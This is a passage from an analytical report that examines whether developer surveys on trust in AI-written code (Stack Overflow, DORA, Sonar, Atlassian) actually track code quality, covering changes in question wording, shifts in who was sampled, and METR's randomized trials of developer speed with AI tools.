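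Counting the defects that reach users would be more direct, but few companies seem to do it. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations track how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) their AI tools use, while only 22% said they track such defects.

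## Whether developers' trust follows the quality of the code

Asking developers whether they trust AI-written code is much easier than counting the defects that reach users. If their trust rose and fell with the quality of the code, surveys would be a convenient way to track the gap.

In October, Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, published its latest annual survey, which had 30,903 responses. It reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Between 2024 and 2025, by contrast, the share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% to 33% and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, while the share who used the tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%.

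These figures would mean that trust fell by about a quarter in one year and then more than doubled in the next. Code quality is unlikely to have changed that way. Much of both swings comes from changes in what Stack Overflow asked and whom.

### A different question in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it asked about trust in the output more generally, and most of the answer options described when people trust it.

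| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines everyone who trusts AI for something. It includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. People who trust output they can easily verify could have given any answer to the old question. The comparison also gets the earlier figure wrong, which Stack Overflow (2025) put at 33%, not 31%.

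### Who answered in 2025

The wording of the trust question stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, but a different group of people answered it. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered the question and about 37,600 said they were using AI tools, so it evidently went only to users. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it but only about 26,400 respondents were using AI tools, so at least 6,800 of the answers, or a fifth, must have come from non-users.

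People who don't use AI probably trust it less than users do. The table shows what the 2025 results for users would look like under two assumptions about non-users.

| | 2024, users | 2025, everyone | 2025, users, if all non-users distrust AI | 2025, users, if 70% of non-users distrust AI and 10% trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43% | 33% | 41% | 39% |
| Distrust | 31% | 46% | 32% | 39% |

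Under the first assumption, almost all of the change disappears. Under the second, which is more realistic, trust still falls, but by less than half the published amount.

The same problem affects Stack Overflow's question about whether people view AI tools favourably. The favourable share fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, but in 2024 Stack Overflow asked only people who used AI tools or planned to. If nobody outside that group viewed them favourably in 2025, the share within it was still about 71%.

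In 2026 the favourable share recovered slightly to 62%, but this may reflect a change in who was asked. Stack Overflow seems to have gone back to putting its trust question mainly to AI users. Only 74 people answered that they were unsure about trust or didn't use AI, although Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that just 83% of respondents use any AI tool. If the favourability question also went mainly to users, the 62% should be compared with a figure near 70%, which would mean enthusiasm fell.

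The sample has also changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mostly through its own website, blog and email list. Responses have fallen by more than half since 2024, when there were about 65,000. If developers who are happy with AI have stopped visiting the site, those who remain will tend to be more sceptical.

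Some reports give the fall in trust as 40% to 29% rather than 43% to 33%. The lower figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which doesn't explain them. They probably count only the people who "somewhat" trusted AI (40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025 in the full results), with the decimals dropped, and leave out those who "highly" trusted it (2.7% and 3.1%).

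### A survey in which distrust fell

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys technology workers every year, found that distrust fell over the same period. The share of respondents with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Nearly 5,000 people took part in 2025, and 90% of them used AI at work. About 24% trusted AI-generated code a lot or a great deal, and almost half were in between.

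DORA's scale runs from no trust to a great deal of trust, so it doesn't separate people who distrust the code from those who have no strong view. Its respondents are also volunteers, and Google, which runs the survey, sells AI coding tools. This gives no reason to consider DORA more reliable than Stack Overflow. But if AI-written code had become clearly less trustworthy between 2024 and 2025, trust should have fallen in both surveys.

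### What 96% and 76% mean

Sonar, which sells the code-checking tool SonarQube, has published two surveys. The first, *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), covers 1,149 people surveyed in October 2025, all of whom wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work in the past year. According to Sonar, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code and only 48% always checked it before committing it.

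The 96% in Sonar's *State of Code report series* is the share of developers who don't fully trust the code to be functionally correct. That is a very weak claim, because it covers both developers who think 99 changes out of 100 are correct and developers who think half are wrong. Most developers don't fully trust their colleagues' code either, which is one reason teams review it. The figure might hardly change even if the tools cut their error rate from 50% to 1%.

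The second survey, Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, reports in its headline that AI writes 65% of committed code and 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. The first survey put AI's share at 42%, including code that developers wrote with significant help from AI. If the two figures are comparable and developers commit the same total amount of code, they have 55% more AI code to check (65 ÷ 42 = 1.55). They could fall behind on checking even if the quality of the AI code stayed the same or improved.

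Sonar has a commercial interest in these results. It uses the first survey to promote SonarQube, reporting that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy such tools may also be more careful in other ways, so the survey can't show that SonarQube prevents the outages. The answers about trust may be honest, but the wording "don't fully trust" almost guarantees a large number.

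### Four explanations for falling trust

Users' trust probably did fall somewhat in the Stack Overflow surveys between 2024 and 2025. There are at least four possible reasons.

If developers' trust fell because the code got worse, they should also have rated the tools lower on specific kinds of work, and tests of successive models should show a decline. Neither happened. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 36.0% of respondents said AI handled complex tasks well. The 2025 survey added an option for people who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know. Excluding them, the figure was 35.6%. However, the share who said AI handled complex tasks badly rose from 43% to 48%.

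According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, too early to cover most of the models discussed in earlier sections. The models available then were also improving, at least on the tests in METR's study with maintainers.

Better code could still be more frustrating to work with. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said they had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI code took more time. If better tools mostly eliminate the obvious failures, the remaining ones take longer to find on average, and developers might trust the tools less even as failures become rarer. Stack Overflow hadn't asked about these frustrations before, so the answers can't show whether almost-right code was becoming more common.

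Another possibility is that people gave the tools harder work. If so, trust should fall most among developers who use AI for ambitious tasks, and stay the same or rise for a fixed task. There is good evidence that the work changed. Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code more difficult tasks between February and August 2025, and Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. The steady rating for complex tasks is also consistent with this explanation, because as the tools improved, developers may have counted only harder tasks as complex. But the surveys didn't match trust to particular tasks, so they can't confirm it.

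The third explanation is that the later adopters were more sceptical. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 62% to 79% between the two surveys, so about a fifth of the users in 2025 were probably new. If everyone who used AI in 2024 kept the same opinion, 43% of them would still trust it in 2025. Trust among all users would then fall to about 39%, the figure in the last column of the table above, if only 22% of the new users trusted it.

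Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users feel favourable towards AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. The difference could arise because reluctant newcomers use the tools less, or because people who like a tool use it more, however long they have had it.

Finally, experience may have corrected early optimism. If so, the same people should trust the tools less as they use them, and then settle on a more accurate view. Stack Overflow favours this explanation for people learning to code, and attributes their declining enthusiasm to inaccurate or confusing output. But the apparent fall in learners' trust, from 49% to 37%, has the same problem with non-users as the overall figure.

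A newer survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, fits this explanation better. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Some may have realized their first estimates were too high. Others may be so used to AI that they now compare this week with last month instead of with working without it.

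A change in who was surveyed can account for more than half of the published fall in trust. Of the four explanations, sceptical newcomers and developers correcting their earlier optimism fit the rest of the fall best, and worse code fits it worst. Telling the first two apart would require asking the same developers the same question over several years.

### When developers misjudge their own speed

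In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

So developers who had just done the work misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect. This makes figures such as Atlassian's hard to interpret. If developers overestimated their savings in the first survey and became more realistic by the second, reported savings could fall by half while actual savings grew.

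The METR trial casts less doubt on what developers say about the gap than on their estimates of time saved. Developers can look at the code to judge whether it does what they wanted, but to judge how much time a tool saved, they have to imagine doing the same task without it. The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they were noticing problems even as they overestimated the overall benefit.

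In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. The follow-up study included some of the original developers and a larger group of new recruits.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

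Both follow-up intervals include no effect, but METR thought its estimates probably understated how much AI helped. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to give up their tools. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

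METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data were too weak to show by how much. The models have improved considerably since then, as METR's later pilot with Fable 5 showed, so the trial from early 2025 is a poor guide to how fast developers work now. The trial is still a reason to be wary of self-reports, however fast the tools are, although nobody has shown that developers still misjudge their speed by as much.

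### Trusting a tool and relying on it

Surveys measure trust as an opinion, which is different from reliance, meaning what developers do, such as using the tool, accepting its code or skipping a check. The developers who held back tasks from METR's study relied on AI heavily, whatever they might have said in a survey about its accuracy.

It can make sense for developers to rely on a tool they don't trust, so the high use and low trust in the 2025 survey don't contradict each other. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand, while asking an agent for it and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the result is wrong, the developer discards it and writes the function by hand. With an agent that is right half the time, the average is 45 minutes (15 plus half of 60). In this example, the agent saves time on average if it is right more than a quarter of the time, as long as the developer's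 check catches its mistakes.

When developers were asked about trust in 2026, the most common answer, from 48% of respondents, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify the output. Developers could honestly say this about a tool that is right half the time or one that is right 95% of the time, so their reported trust might not change at all as the gap between intended and delivered output shrinks.

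Developers also keep the tools away from some work where mistakes are costly. In the same survey, 67% used AI to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that agents rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production.

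Developers also don't always check AI code, even when they say they don't fully trust it. In Sonar's first survey, 96% didn't fully trust AI code and 52% didn't always check it, so at least 48% were in both groups. Some of them may skip the check only on trivial changes, which would be sensible. But like the code reviewers who say they are stricter with AI-written changes, they may still miss mistakes despite their stated distrust.

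### Trust as a measure of the gap

Trust also varies far more between groups of developers than the quality of their tools probably does. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Developers in all three countries can use much the same models. Some of the difference may come from the work they do or how they use the tools, but the gap between intended and delivered output is unlikely to be so much smaller in India. The 34-point difference between India and Germany is more than three times the published fall in trust from 2024 to 2025. A modest change in the mix of countries that respondents come from could therefore move the overall figure even if neither the tools nor anyone's opinion had changed.

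Stated trust is therefore a poor measure of the gap. It depends on who answers, how easily they can check the code, how serious a mistake would be for them and what they expected beforehand. A change in trust doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Researchers could learn more from surveys by asking developers narrower questions, such as how many of their last ten tasks with an agent needed a correction, how long the corrections took, and whether the agent had misunderstood the request or written faulty code. If the same developers answered every few months and shared their session logs, researchers could check how accurately they remembered.
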